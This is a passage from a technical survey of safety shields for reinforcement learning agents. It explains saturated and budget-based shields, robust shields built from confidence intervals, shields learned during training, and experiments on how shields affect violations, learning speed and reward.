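This example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any p from 0 to 1, a shield can let the agent take the risky action with probability up to p in the left branch and up to 1 − p in the right one. The highest total risk under each of these shields is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Safety alone gives no reason to prefer one value of p to another, even if the risky action earns a large reward on the left and almost nothing on the right.

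Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists whenever at least one safe policy does, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They approach it step by step, using a log of what the agent has tried to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry in the log, which consists of a history and the choice the agent wanted to make after it.
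3. Calculate the highest violation probability that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed this choice.
4. Add the choice if that probability is within the threshold, and otherwise leave it out.

If the risky action on the left comes first in the log, the shield accepts it and later rejects the one on the right. If the order is reversed, the shield accepts the one on the right. A useless risk early in the log can therefore use up the allowance needed for a valuable one later.

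An online version starts without a log and adds choices after each episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. It has to wait until the episode ends because updating sooner would allow the risky action in whichever branch the agent entered, and an agent that is risky in both branches would then be certain to break the rule.

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on a power-management task, in which a controller tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. The results below are for a greedy agent, which pursues reward and disregards safety, with a threshold of 0.01:

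| Shield | Probability of a violation | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 100% |
| Additive comparison with the safest action | 0.479 | about 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.165 | about 100% |
| Built from a log (offline) | 0.010 | 79.2% |
| Built during the run (online) | 0.010 | 79.0% |
| Absolute | 0.000 | 77.1% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 76.7% |

The additive shield did not reduce the risk at all. The optimistic shield reduced it, but the risk was still more than 16 times the threshold. The offline shield used the whole allowance without exceeding it. However, it allowed only about two percentage points more of the agent's choices than the absolute shield, which is a small gain for a more complicated construction.

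The gain can be much larger. In the grid with the pit, the greedy agent's own risk was 12.5%, so its whole policy was safe at a threshold of 0.2. At that threshold, the offline shield allowed 96.8% of choices, compared with 2% for the absolute shield. At a threshold of 0.05, the offline shield also allowed only 2%. A designer therefore can't predict the benefit from the threshold alone, because it also depends on the sizes of the risks in the task.

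The method's results also depend on the log, which held a million steps of experience for each offline shield. In one drone task, a shield built from the log of an agent that acted at random allowed no more choices than the absolute shield, probably because such an agent seldom repeats a long history. The additive shield allowed more choices there and, at a threshold of 0.2, happened to stay within the limit. A memoryless variant, which judges a choice by the current state alone, needs less data to generalise. In the power-management task at a threshold of 0.2, it allowed 92.4% of choices, slightly more than the 90.8% allowed by the version with memory. But in the grid with the pit at a threshold of 0.1, it allowed 2%, compared with 20.2% for the version with memory.

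### Giving the agent a violation budget

Another solution is for the agent to commit in advance to how much risk it will take in each branch. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a violation budget that equals the threshold at the start of a run. At every step, the agent chooses an action and how to divide its remaining budget among the possible next states.

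Let β(s) be an upper bound on the minimal violation probability from state s, with a value of 1 for error states. If the agent is in state s with budget q and chooses action a, it declares a budget b(s′) between 0 and 1 for every possible next state s′. The declaration has to meet two conditions:

- b(s′) ≥ β(s′), so that the agent can continue from every next state without overspending.
- Σ P(s, a, s′) × b(s′) ≤ q, so that the average of the new budgets is no more than the current one.

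The environment then determines the next state, and the agent continues with the budget it declared for that state. If the agent chooses randomly among several actions, the second condition applies to the average over its choice.

These conditions keep the probability of a violation from any state within that state's budget. With no steps left, this holds because an error state has a budget of 1 and in any other state no violation has happened. Suppose it also holds with n steps left. With n + 1 steps left, the probability of a violation is the average over the next states of the probability with n steps left. This is at most the average of the declared budgets, which is at most q. By induction, the probability of a violation from the start never exceeds the threshold, however long the run lasts.

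The agent also always has a valid option, because β must be chosen so that in every state, some action has an average next β no higher than the current one. The agent can take that action and declare b = β. Ordinary value iteration can underestimate risks, which could give the agent too little budget to continue, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, a version that also computes an upper bound.

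### The two branches with a budget

In the two-branch example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it between the branches before one is selected at random. Taking the risky action with probability 1 requires a budget of 1, because that action leads to an error state.

| Budget declared for the left branch | Budget declared for the right branch | Average | Valid? | What the agent may do |
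|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes | take the risky action on the left only |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | take the risky action on the right only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | take the risky action with probability up to 0.5 in either branch |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | |

Suppose the risky action is worth 10 on the left and 3 on the right, and the safe action is worth 0. The best declaration is 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and the agent can learn this from its rewards. With a saturated shield, the side on which the risky action is allowed would instead depend on the designer's choice or the order of the log.

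The budget also enforces the threshold in the four-step example. With a budget of 0.1, choosing B at step 1 uses 0.1 × 1 on the error state and leaves nothing for later steps. If the threshold were 0.2, the condition would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.2, so the agent could keep a budget of b = 0.111 after surviving B. This is more than the 0.1 that subtraction would give, because the agent needs the remaining budget in only 90% of runs. A fixed threshold at every step would give the agent the full 0.2 again, which is why the total probability of violation can grow so large.

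### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if β is exact, the best policy under their shield is also the best of all safe policies. This may seem to conflict with Heck and colleagues' theorem, since the shield makes every policy safe, apparently without excluding any better safe policy.

The two results differ in what the shield receives. In the impossibility proof, the shield has only the run so far and the current choice, and it must pass every safe policy unchanged. A budget shield also receives the agent's declaration of a budget for each branch, made before chance picks the branch. The policy "risky on the left, safe on the right" passes with a budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and the reverse policy passes with the budgets swapped. No single declaration lets both policies through unchanged, and an agent that would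 take the risky action in both branches has no valid declaration.

The two results also use different standards. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to models learned from data, states the optimality condition precisely. For every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield must earn at least as much return, up to a small error. This condition doesn't cover an agent that makes no declarations. If a program declared 0.5 for both branches on the agent's behalf, the shield would interfere with both of the safe policies that take a risk on only one branch. A designer therefore can't add a budget shield to a finished agent and expect it to leave all safe behaviour unchanged. The agent has to learn how to divide its budget, or someone has to work out the right declarations for it.

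The 2026 paper also bounds the loss from an inexact β. Let d be the largest amount by which β overestimates the true minimal risk in any state, and let p be the threshold. Define

e = d / (d + p − β(s₀))

If the total return of every run lies between −B and B, the shield lowers expected return by at most 2Be. For example, with d = 0.001, p = 0.05 and β(s₀) = 0.01, e is about 0.024, so the loss is at most about 5% of B. The bound requires β(s₀) to be strictly below the threshold. If the two are nearly equal, even a small error in β can leave the agent almost no room to take risks.

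When the shield's model merges several environment states into one, the optimality proof also requires each sequence of merged states and actions to correspond to only one real sequence. Otherwise the best safe policy might behave differently in two situations that are identical in the shield's model. The safety proof does not need this condition.

A budget makes learning harder because the agent's state includes a real number and its action includes a budget for every possible next state. In the 2025 experiments, the shielded agents stayed within their thresholds throughout training but usually learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded ones.

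The threshold also applies to each episode separately. With a threshold of 1%, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may break the rule in up to 100 of them on average. A designer can guarantee at most a 1% chance of any violation during all of training by setting the threshold for each episode to one in a million.

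## Shields for environments whose dynamics are unknown

Designers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know how the environment works. If they knew all the probabilities and rewards, a planning algorithm could compute a good policy directly. But a shield needs a model of the parts of the environment that affect safety. For a robot on an unfamiliar floor, someone has to estimate from data how often it slips, and some of those data have to come from actual slips. So for each method below, it matters which system has the accidents during data collection, and whether the rule holds from the agent's first step or only later.

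### What data cannot rule out

Suppose a robot crosses a wet patch 1,000 times without slipping. The obvious estimate of the probability of a slip is 0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.0037. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard one for probabilities estimated from counts. After N trials without a slip, its upper end is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

where τ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value, here 0.05. If the true probability were above 0.0037, a run of 1,000 crossings without a slip would have a chance of less than 2.5%.

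More trials bring the upper end closer to 0, but it never reaches 0. A shield with an absolute guarantee needs a list of what can't happen, which no amount of data can provide.

The usual solution is to assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability p_min. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also do this in their 2026 paper on robust shielding. If the lower ends of the intervals for all the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, any unseen outcome would have a probability below p_min, so it is ruled out. In the example, "no slip" is the only outcome seen, and its interval starts at 0.9963. That is enough to rule out slipping if p_min is 0.01. If p_min is 0.001, ruling it out takes about 3,700 crossings without a slip.

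The designer has to supply p_min, the lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities, and the data can't confirm it. If the designer sets p_min to 0.001 but the robot slips on a certain floor once in 10,000 crossings, the assumption is false, and the robot would probably cross that floor thousands of times before anyone noticed.

### Guarding against the worst probabilities the data allow

A shield that accepts a small probability of violation can make better use of data, because it doesn't need any probability to be exactly zero. The robust shield, published in June 2026, works in four steps:

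1. For every state and action in the shield's model, take the action many times and count the next states.
2. Put a confidence interval around the probability of each transition.
3. Choose the intervals wide enough that all of them are right at once with the desired confidence.
4. Compute the shield against the worst probabilities that fit the intervals.

Step 3 makes the intervals much wider. If there are ψ possible transitions and each interval has a probability of at most τ of failing to contain the true value, the chance that at least one fails is at most ψτ. One test environment, a grid with 225 states and 5 actions, has up to 225² × 5 = 253,125 transitions if nobody knows which ones exist. For an overall confidence of 95%, τ has to be about 0.0000002. After 1,000 trials without a slip, the upper end of the interval is then 0.016 instead of 0.0037.

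Step 3 produces a robust MDP, which gives each action a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single one. Step 4 treats this MDP as a game in which an adversary picks the distribution from each set. This adversary is weaker than a safety game's adversary, which can pick any outcome the model permits.

Take a drone that flies in the far lane past a building. The table gives the risk of a crash from each position it might reach next, along with made-up estimates and intervals:

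| Next position | Risk from there | Estimated probability | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Near lane | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Far lane | 0 | 0.84 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 |

The adversary moves as much probability as it can to the most dangerous positions. The near lane gets only 0.16, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the far lane has at least 0.80. The estimated risk is 0.02 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 3.4%, but the worst case is 5.6%. With a 5% threshold, a shield built on the estimates would allow this move, but a robust shield would block it.

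Repeating this calculation backwards through the model gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in every state. The agent then divides a violation budget among the next states as before, but the average of the new budgets must stay within the current one even under the worst-case probabilities.

The adversary may pick different probabilities in each state and on each visit. Real wind would affect neighbouring positions similarly, so the method overstates the risk. Accounting for such dependencies would make the computation NP-hard in general.

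### What the robust shield guarantees

Under the soundness theorem, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the violation threshold in the real environment if three conditions hold. The intervals must contain all the true probabilities, the worst-case risk from the start must be within the threshold, and states that the shield's model merges must behave alike with respect to safety. The guarantee then holds from the agent's first training step.

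The confidence level and the risk threshold are separate numbers. In one experiment, the shield must keep each run's risk of a violation below 5%, and the confidence in the intervals is 95%. The confidence level applies to the data, which the designer collects once, rather than to each run. If the data happen to be misleading, every later run uses the same faulty shield.

A second theorem bounds how much reward is lost by using the shield instead of the best safe policy for the real environment. This loss shrinks towards zero as the intervals narrow and the computed risks become exact. The conditions are the same as for the earlier bound on budget shields, except that the worst-case risk from the start must now be below the threshold. For undiscounted returns, the environment must be finite, and the data must also be sufficient to determine which transitions exist.

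The bound is very loose. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, some policy beats the threshold by 0.03 even in the worst case, and the true probabilities differ from those the intervals allow by at most 0.001. Even with all other errors set to zero, the bound on the loss is about 95% of the range of possible returns. If the probabilities differed by at most 0.00001, the bound would be about 13%, but estimating a probability of 0.1 that closely takes more than three billion samples. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as proof that more data eventually remove the loss, and experiments are needed to find out how much data a particular task requires.

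### Robust shields in experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested three environments in two variants each:

- In media streaming, the agent tries to keep a buffer from running empty. One variant limits how often it may use the fast download, and the other limits a danger level that fast downloads tend to raise.
- In a 15 × 15 grid, a robot slips on 10% of its moves and must avoid bombs. In the other variant, it must reach a medic within ten steps of touching a bomb and stay there for a second step.
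- In Pacman, the player collects coins and must avoid a ghost. In the other variant, 10% of the player's moves go wrong.

The required probability of keeping the rule ranged from 50% to 99%. The shield's model leaves out Pacman's coins, which alone can have up to 2²⁸ arrangements, and has only 4,624 states.

The experiments compared robust shields with a shield built from the exact transition probabilities and a shield built from point estimates, which uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Each action was sampled between 10 and 20,000 times in each state. One robust shield was given a list of the transitions that exist, and another was given only p_min, a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

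The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be computed. With too few samples, the worst case was sometimes so bad that no shield existed, as in Pacman with unreliable moves. Reward under the robust shields was low with few samples and approached that under the exact shield as the samples increased. The shield built on point estimates often led to higher reward, but it frequently missed the required safety level at small to moderate sample sizes.

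A shield that uses the observed accident rate as the true risk can allow moves that exceed the risk limit. Suppose a move has a true risk of 6% and the limit is 5%. In 100 trials, there is a 44% chance of seeing five or fewer accidents, and the shield would then allow the move. Over thousands of moves, it will allow many whose risk was underestimated.

The evidence on safety levels is weaker than it appears because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. Even 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a safety level as low as 78%. The reported figures are more reliable than a single evaluation because they average over training and three random seeds.

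The data came from a simulator, so collecting them caused no harm. For the 225-state grid, taking 20,000 samples of each action in each state required 22.5 million moves, including moves onto bombs. The simulator must also be able to start from any state. If a physical robot collected the data, it would be at risk, and only the agent trained later would benefit.

The agent trained in the same simulator that supplied the samples, so the experiments don't test what happens when the simulator differs from the real environment. In that case, the intervals would be narrow but centered on the wrong values.

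### Untried actions

Without a simulator or earlier records, the agent has to gather the data itself, and the shield needs a rule for untried actions. For such an action, the interval for every transition probability runs from 0 to 1, so a robust shield has to treat the action as leading straight to a violation. With no data at all, a robust shield therefore either blocks every action or cannot be constructed.

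A shield can treat the unknown as dangerous if enough else is known. Corsi and colleagues' shield for a car-like robot treats everything out of view as dangerous, which keeps the robot safe from the first step. But the designers know how the robot moves and lack only the positions of the obstacles. If they didn't know its dynamics either, they couldn't show that even braking is safe.

Shields that learn their model during training tend to treat untried actions as harmless. This lets the agent explore, but the shield does not prevent the first accident of each kind.

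Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn an automaton while the agent trains. Their program arranges all the sequences of events so far in a tree, then merges nodes whose recorded futures don't contradict each other. Merging lets the shield generalise, so if opening the tank's valve twice in quick succession broke the rule in one situation, the shield can block it in others merged with that one.

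Early in training, there is little evidence against merging any two nodes, so the standard algorithm merges too many and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore allow a merge only if the two nodes share a long enough stretch of future events. They also make every untried action lead to an extra state that counts as safe.

The shield is provably safe once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, but it will happen eventually if the agent keeps trying all allowed actions and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. The method also assumes that the agent's and the environment's actions together determine the next event, so the shield must be able to observe any chance event. Randomness that the shield couldn't observe was removed for the experiments.

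The shield reduced the number of training episodes with a violation in all seven benchmarks. The number fell by about 77% in a car-racing game, but only by about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid with a second robot. In that grid, the final policies trained with the shield were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without it, probably because the shield had generalised too far and blocked useful exploration.

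In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) handle environments with random outcomes. Their program also merges nodes of a tree, but it uses a statistical test to decide whether two nodes have similar futures. This produces an MDP with estimated probabilities. The first shield allows every action. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new MDP from all the data so far and computes a new shield from it.

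During training, they assume that an untried action leaves the agent where it is. For the final shield, used after training, they instead assume that every untried action breaks the rule. This seems sensible, since exploration is over by then. But the probabilities are still point estimates, so the final shield has the same weakness as the one in the Pacman experiment.

The experiments used 24 slippery grids with pits. The designer still had to choose what the shield observed, in this case the type of ground and whether each neighbouring cell had a pit. In one family of grids, shielded and unshielded agents did equally well in the three smallest. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still weren't reaching the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In another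 family, where the pits were farther from the best paths, the shield made hardly any difference.

The shield began to protect the agents only later in training, however. In the fourth grid of the first family, the average return during the first episodes was about −100, the penalty for falling into a pit. Agents with and without a shield fell in during nearly all of these episodes.

### RECREG

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents one framework for both known and unknown dynamics. It simultaneously trains a task policy to maximize reward and a recovery policy solely to maintain safety. The recovery policy's penalty for a violation is not discounted over time, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

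When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the recovery policy from then on. If the estimate is below a limit εₜ for step t, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

The limits for all steps must add up to no more than ε, the accepted risk for the run. If ε is 5%, each limit could be 0.05% in a run of 100 steps. In an endless run, each limit could be 3.04% divided by the square of the step number, which gives 3.04%, 0.76%, 0.34% and so on. Using these limits is simpler than using a violation budget, which the agent has to divide among the next states.

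According to the first theorem, the risk of the whole run is at most ε if the recovery policy's own risk from the start is below ε. This needs a correction because the proof doesn't fully count the risk of steps on which the recovery policy acts. Suppose ε is 5% and the limits are 3%, then 2%, then 0. At the first step, the task policy's proposal is too risky, so the recovery policy acts instead, and its action causes a crash 4% of the time. If the drone survives, the shield allows an action with a risk of 1.9%. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.019, or about 5.8%, which exceeds ε. The bound is correct if the limits add up to ε minus the recovery policy's initial risk.

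The three modes of RECREG differ in how they estimate risk:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | At the first step |
| Model-based | Transition counts and a model checker | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Updates similar to Q-learning | In the limit |

The last two modes also assume that every excessive risk shows up within a finite horizon H. For example, a submarine that fails to surface runs out of oxygen within a known time.

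In the model-based mode, the required number of visits to each state and action grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the accepted error in the risk estimate and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. For a grid with 225 states and 5 actions, a horizon of 10, an ε′ of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, this comes to about two billion visits each, leaving aside a constant factor. "Every state and action" includes flying into the wall. Taken literally, the guarantee begins only after the agent has done the forbidden thing an enormous number of times.

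The model-free guarantee is weaker still. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the shield, which "may be wrong at first", eventually stops making mistakes if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A working shield interferes with this condition. The risk estimates change only for executed actions, so if the shield wrongly blocks an action early on, the agent may never collect the data needed to correct the estimate.

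In practice the agents learned from far less data than the theorem asks for. The table shows how often they kept the rule in four of the nine settings, averaged over the last 100 training episodes and ten runs:

| Environment | Required | Q-learning without a shield | Model-free RECREG | Model-based RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 0% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 36.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
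| Larger bomb grid, third rule | 99% | 0% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 39.6% | 89.4% | 98.4% |

Each version's average fell below the required level in four of the nine settings, always where that level was 99%. Some of these gaps were within the margin of error, but the model-free version's gap in Pacman was not. The model-based version came much closer to the required level in Pacman, but its reward was only 0.06, against 0.91 for the model-free version. These figures are from the end of training and don't cover the period when the shield was still learning.

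With known dynamics, the exact mode earned more reward than the budget shield in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. They attribute the difference to the budget shield's larger set of choices.

### Shields that learn from images

Counting transitions is impractical when the agent sees only a screen, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. For such tasks, RECREG uses DreamerV3, which compresses images into a latent state (a compact set of numbers) and trains a neural network to predict how that state will change. To check an action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps in which the agent takes the action and then follows the recovery policy. If more than 1% contain a predicted violation, the recovery policy takes over.

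One test used the Atari game Seaquest, with a rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield cut the violation rate by 86% compared with DreamerV3 alone and raised the average return from 2,440 to 2,700. With a rule closer to ordinary good play, it cut the violation rate by only 16%. In a simulated driving task with hazards on the ground, it cut the violation rate by 96%, but the return fell by more than half. An earlier shield that also used imagined futures reduced violations by about as much.

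These reductions are useful, but the safety theorems don't apply, because they require the neural network's predictions to be accurate enough and nobody has put intervals around those predictions. Goodall and Belardinelli also sample too few imagined futures. Their own formula calls for more than 100,000 per decision at the accuracy and confidence they list among their settings. A fixed limit of 1% at every step also doesn't cap the risk over a whole game, which can last 27,000 steps. At the start of training, the network has trained on almost no data, so its predictions offer the agent little protection.

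## What experiments show about violations, learning speed and reward

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five simulated tasks and found that shielded agents never broke the rule, usually learned faster than unshielded ones, and earned at least as much reward. Later experiments with models written in advance confirm that shielded agents don't break the rule, as the correctness theorem predicts. Learning speed and reward depend on the task, how much risk the shield allows, and how the shield changes the agent's actions.

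### The 2018 experiments

| Task | Learner | Rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid: visit coloured regions in a fixed order | Q-learning with a table | Never hit a wall, and never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | No violations, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid: visit two regions in order while an opponent circles the centre | Q-learning with a table | Never hit a wall or the opponent | No violations, faster learning |
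| Drive a car clockwise around a block | Deep Q-network | Never hit a wall | No crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest | Deep Q-network | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not while there is enough oxygen and no diver on board | No violations, no change in score |
| Hot-water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm | Never overflow or run dry, and hold each valve setting for three seconds | Same optimal policy, reached much sooner |

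In the grid worlds, some of the faster learning may come from the ranked lists of proposed actions, which let an agent update several table entries in one step. The learning curves don't separate this effect from the benefit of avoiding crashes.

On the 15 × 9 grid, only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path. In principle, a penalty shouldn't change which path is best, because the agent can avoid it by proposing only safe actions. The penalised agents may not have finished learning. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain the result or state how many training runs each curve represents.

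### Violations

Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 review includes a delivery task with two drones. They used masked PPO and modelled the second drone as an adversary that tries to cause a collision, so the shield's guarantee holds whatever that drone does. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided, while the unshielded one kept colliding until it learned to avoid the other drone.

Pranger and Könighofer published two more comparisons in June 2026, also with PPO and five runs per setting. In one grid world, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and slips sideways with probability 0.1. Shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed only a few falls into the lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the other grid world, an agent with a zero-risk shield persistently avoided a patrolling adversary, while the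 unshielded agent never learned to.

When a zero-risk shield's model matches the simulator, any violation would point to a software bug. These experiments therefore can't show whether a designer would model a real environment correctly. Pranger and Könighofer's grids are an extreme case, because their library generates the shield's model from the environment's definition. Similarly, when Krasowski and colleagues added random disturbances to a simulated quadrotor, they drew them from the bounded set that their shield assumed.

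In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, unshielded agents still broke the rule after training had converged, so a high, stable reward is no evidence that an agent has become safe.

### Why shielded agents often learn faster

Carr and colleagues ran the most detailed study of learning speed, on six grid tasks in which the agent can't observe its full state. In one, Obstacle, the agent moves through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. An agent that moves at random without a shield hits a trap after about 12 steps on average, and about 95% of its episodes end in failure. With the shield it can't hit a trap, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average. A shielded learner therefore gets the reward for reaching the exit far more often early in training.

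Penalties can also teach an unshielded agent to avoid the task. In another of the six tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the opposite corner, loses 1,000 if a patrolling robot catches it, and loses 1 for each step. The unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the robots couldn't reach. Its average return was −100, while the best possible return was 991. A shield that prevents capture removes the agent's incentive to stay there.

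Könighofer and colleagues give a similar explanation for their delivery drone. The hard part of its task was avoiding the second drone. Because the shield handled this, the agent only had to learn the route, and it converged in a fraction of the time.

A shield's model also contains information that an ordinary learner lacks, which could by itself explain the faster learning. Carr and colleagues tested this by giving unshielded agents a list of the states they might be in. The list sped up learning, but less than the shield did. In Obstacle, they also gave an unshielded agent the shield's list of allowed actions as an extra input. That agent still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the basic observations, so most of the benefit in that task came from blocking disallowed actions.

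The shield made little difference in the Evade task, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. An agent acting at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, so even shielded learners rarely received the reward. The shield often blocked nothing, and the actions it did block would seldom have led to a collision. Of the five learning algorithms Carr and colleagues tested, the two based on deep Q-learning struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

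### When a shield slows learning

Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because a restrictive one limits exploration. Experience of unsafe states can help a neural network generalise. For example, a car that has hit a few walls has data about what happens near them, which may help it judge how fast it can safely pass one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) reports that using a safety filter throughout training typically took longer than training an agent without it and adding it afterwards. However, the agents trained without the filter also ignored collisions, so they were learning an easier task.

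Action aliasing can also slow learning, because the agent can't tell which of several blocked proposals was closest to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues measured the effect with seven training runs per setting on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy is deterministic, several runs failed to converge when the learner treated the shield as part of its policy, but none did when it treated the shield as part of the environment.

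Penalising the distance between proposed and executed actions largely solved the problem. With this change, the best version with the shield inside the policy did at least as well on every task as the penalised version with the shield in the environment. But training took 3 to 12 times as long, because the program also had to calculate how each correction depends on the proposal.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even on tasks where the best action is already safe, agents with unmodified safety mechanisms performed worse than agents trained without any. Adding a penalty term improved the results in most cases.

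### How much reward a shield costs

In their drone task with wind, Könighofer and colleagues compared an unshielded agent with three pre-shields that looked 20 steps ahead and accepted risks of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. A lower threshold led to fewer collisions, but the effect on reward was less simple:

| Shield | Path the agent learned | Learning speed and reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | The shortest path, through a narrow gap | Slower, with less reward than at 0.03 or 0.05 |
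| Threshold 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Fastest, with the highest reward |
| Threshold 0 | All the way around a building | Slower, with less reward than at 0.03 or 0.05 |

The zero-risk shield reduced the agent's reward because it blocked the passage between the buildings entirely. The other two shields left the passage open and blocked only the riskiest ways of flying through it.

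These two shields led to more reward than no shield because they kept their agents away from the worse policy that the unshielded drone had settled on. That drone could have earned as much by flying the same slightly wider path. A pre-shield only removes options, so it can't raise the highest return possible in an environment. A learner that always found the best policy would therefore gain no reward from a shield and might lose some.

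Carr and colleagues found a case in which the shield clearly reduced reward. A rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel, and its movements are uncertain. The shield made the rover go back and recharge before it got too far from a charging station, so it sometimes needed several attempts to reach the goal. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover obeyed the rule but never had time to reach the goal. An unshielded rover risked running out of fuel and reached the goal in under 13 steps in many episodes, though not all. With longer episodes, the shielded rover's disadvantage disappeared.

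### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues published the first benchmark that compares masking with two ways of correcting unsafe actions. Replacement, in their version, substitutes a random safe action, and projection picks the nearest safe one. They tested all three methods on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor.

All three methods prevented every violation. Shielded agents converged about as fast as unshielded agents or faster, and they earned more reward early in training. On the quadrotor, replacement gave the highest average reward. When agents also received a penalty for each correction, both replacement and projection beat the average unshielded agent.

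This ranking doesn't settle which method is best. Masking may have done poorly because its formula for continuous actions is limited. Krasowski and colleagues report that masking is easy to implement and performs well when the list of actions is finite. They also found that replacement relied on the safety mechanism least, but they measured reliance differently for masking. For replacement and projection, they counted the steps on which the mechanism changed the action. For masking, they compared the size of the safe set with its size when the quadrotor is at rest in its target position.

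Two driving studies had conflicting results. In one, masking converged slightly faster than projection. In the other, the masked agent reached its goal less often, possibly because it had only three actions to choose from.

Newer results suggest that the benefit of penalties depends on how close the best actions are to unsafe ones. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties clearly helped A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy, on the pendulum and the quadrotor, where safe behaviour also earns high reward. Penalties slightly reduced A2C's reward when it had to steer around obstacles, because the shortest route passes right next to them. The main results use the best of four penalty strengths for each task, so a designer who has to guess the strength may do worse. On the pendulum, a large penalty could reduce performance considerably.

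For robot arms, *X-Safe* (2026) corrects an unsafe movement while keeping to the direction the policy proposed. It avoids projection because projection often makes learning and deployment unstable.

### Removing the shield after training

Carr and colleagues also tested whether an agent stays safe once its shield is gone. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. Some agents lost their shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes. For others, the shield then acted with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the counts are averages over the six tasks:

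| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed abruptly, the agents broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes because they had never learned to avoid forbidden actions. When the shield is removed gradually, it occasionally lets an agent take a forbidden action and receive the penalty, but still blocks most of its mistakes.

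The 27 violations partly reflect the protection the fading shield still provided, but the 5 after learning show that the agents had largely learned to avoid violations without it. This does not guarantee that they will always avoid them. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too conservative and a violation would be unfortunate rather than critical.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use a central safety filter based on control barrier functions to keep teams of robots from colliding. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the available time, and it requires the state and proposed action of every robot. They therefore want to use it only for training. However, agents trained behind the filter with soft actor-critic collided in 98% of episodes when it was switched off.

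They give two reasons. The filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals, so the agent overvalues them. It also keeps the robots out of situations close to a collision, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape one. Their method learns only from the actions that the robots actually executed. It also generates artificial near-collisions, so the robots never have to enter real ones, and trains the policy to imitate the filter's output in each.

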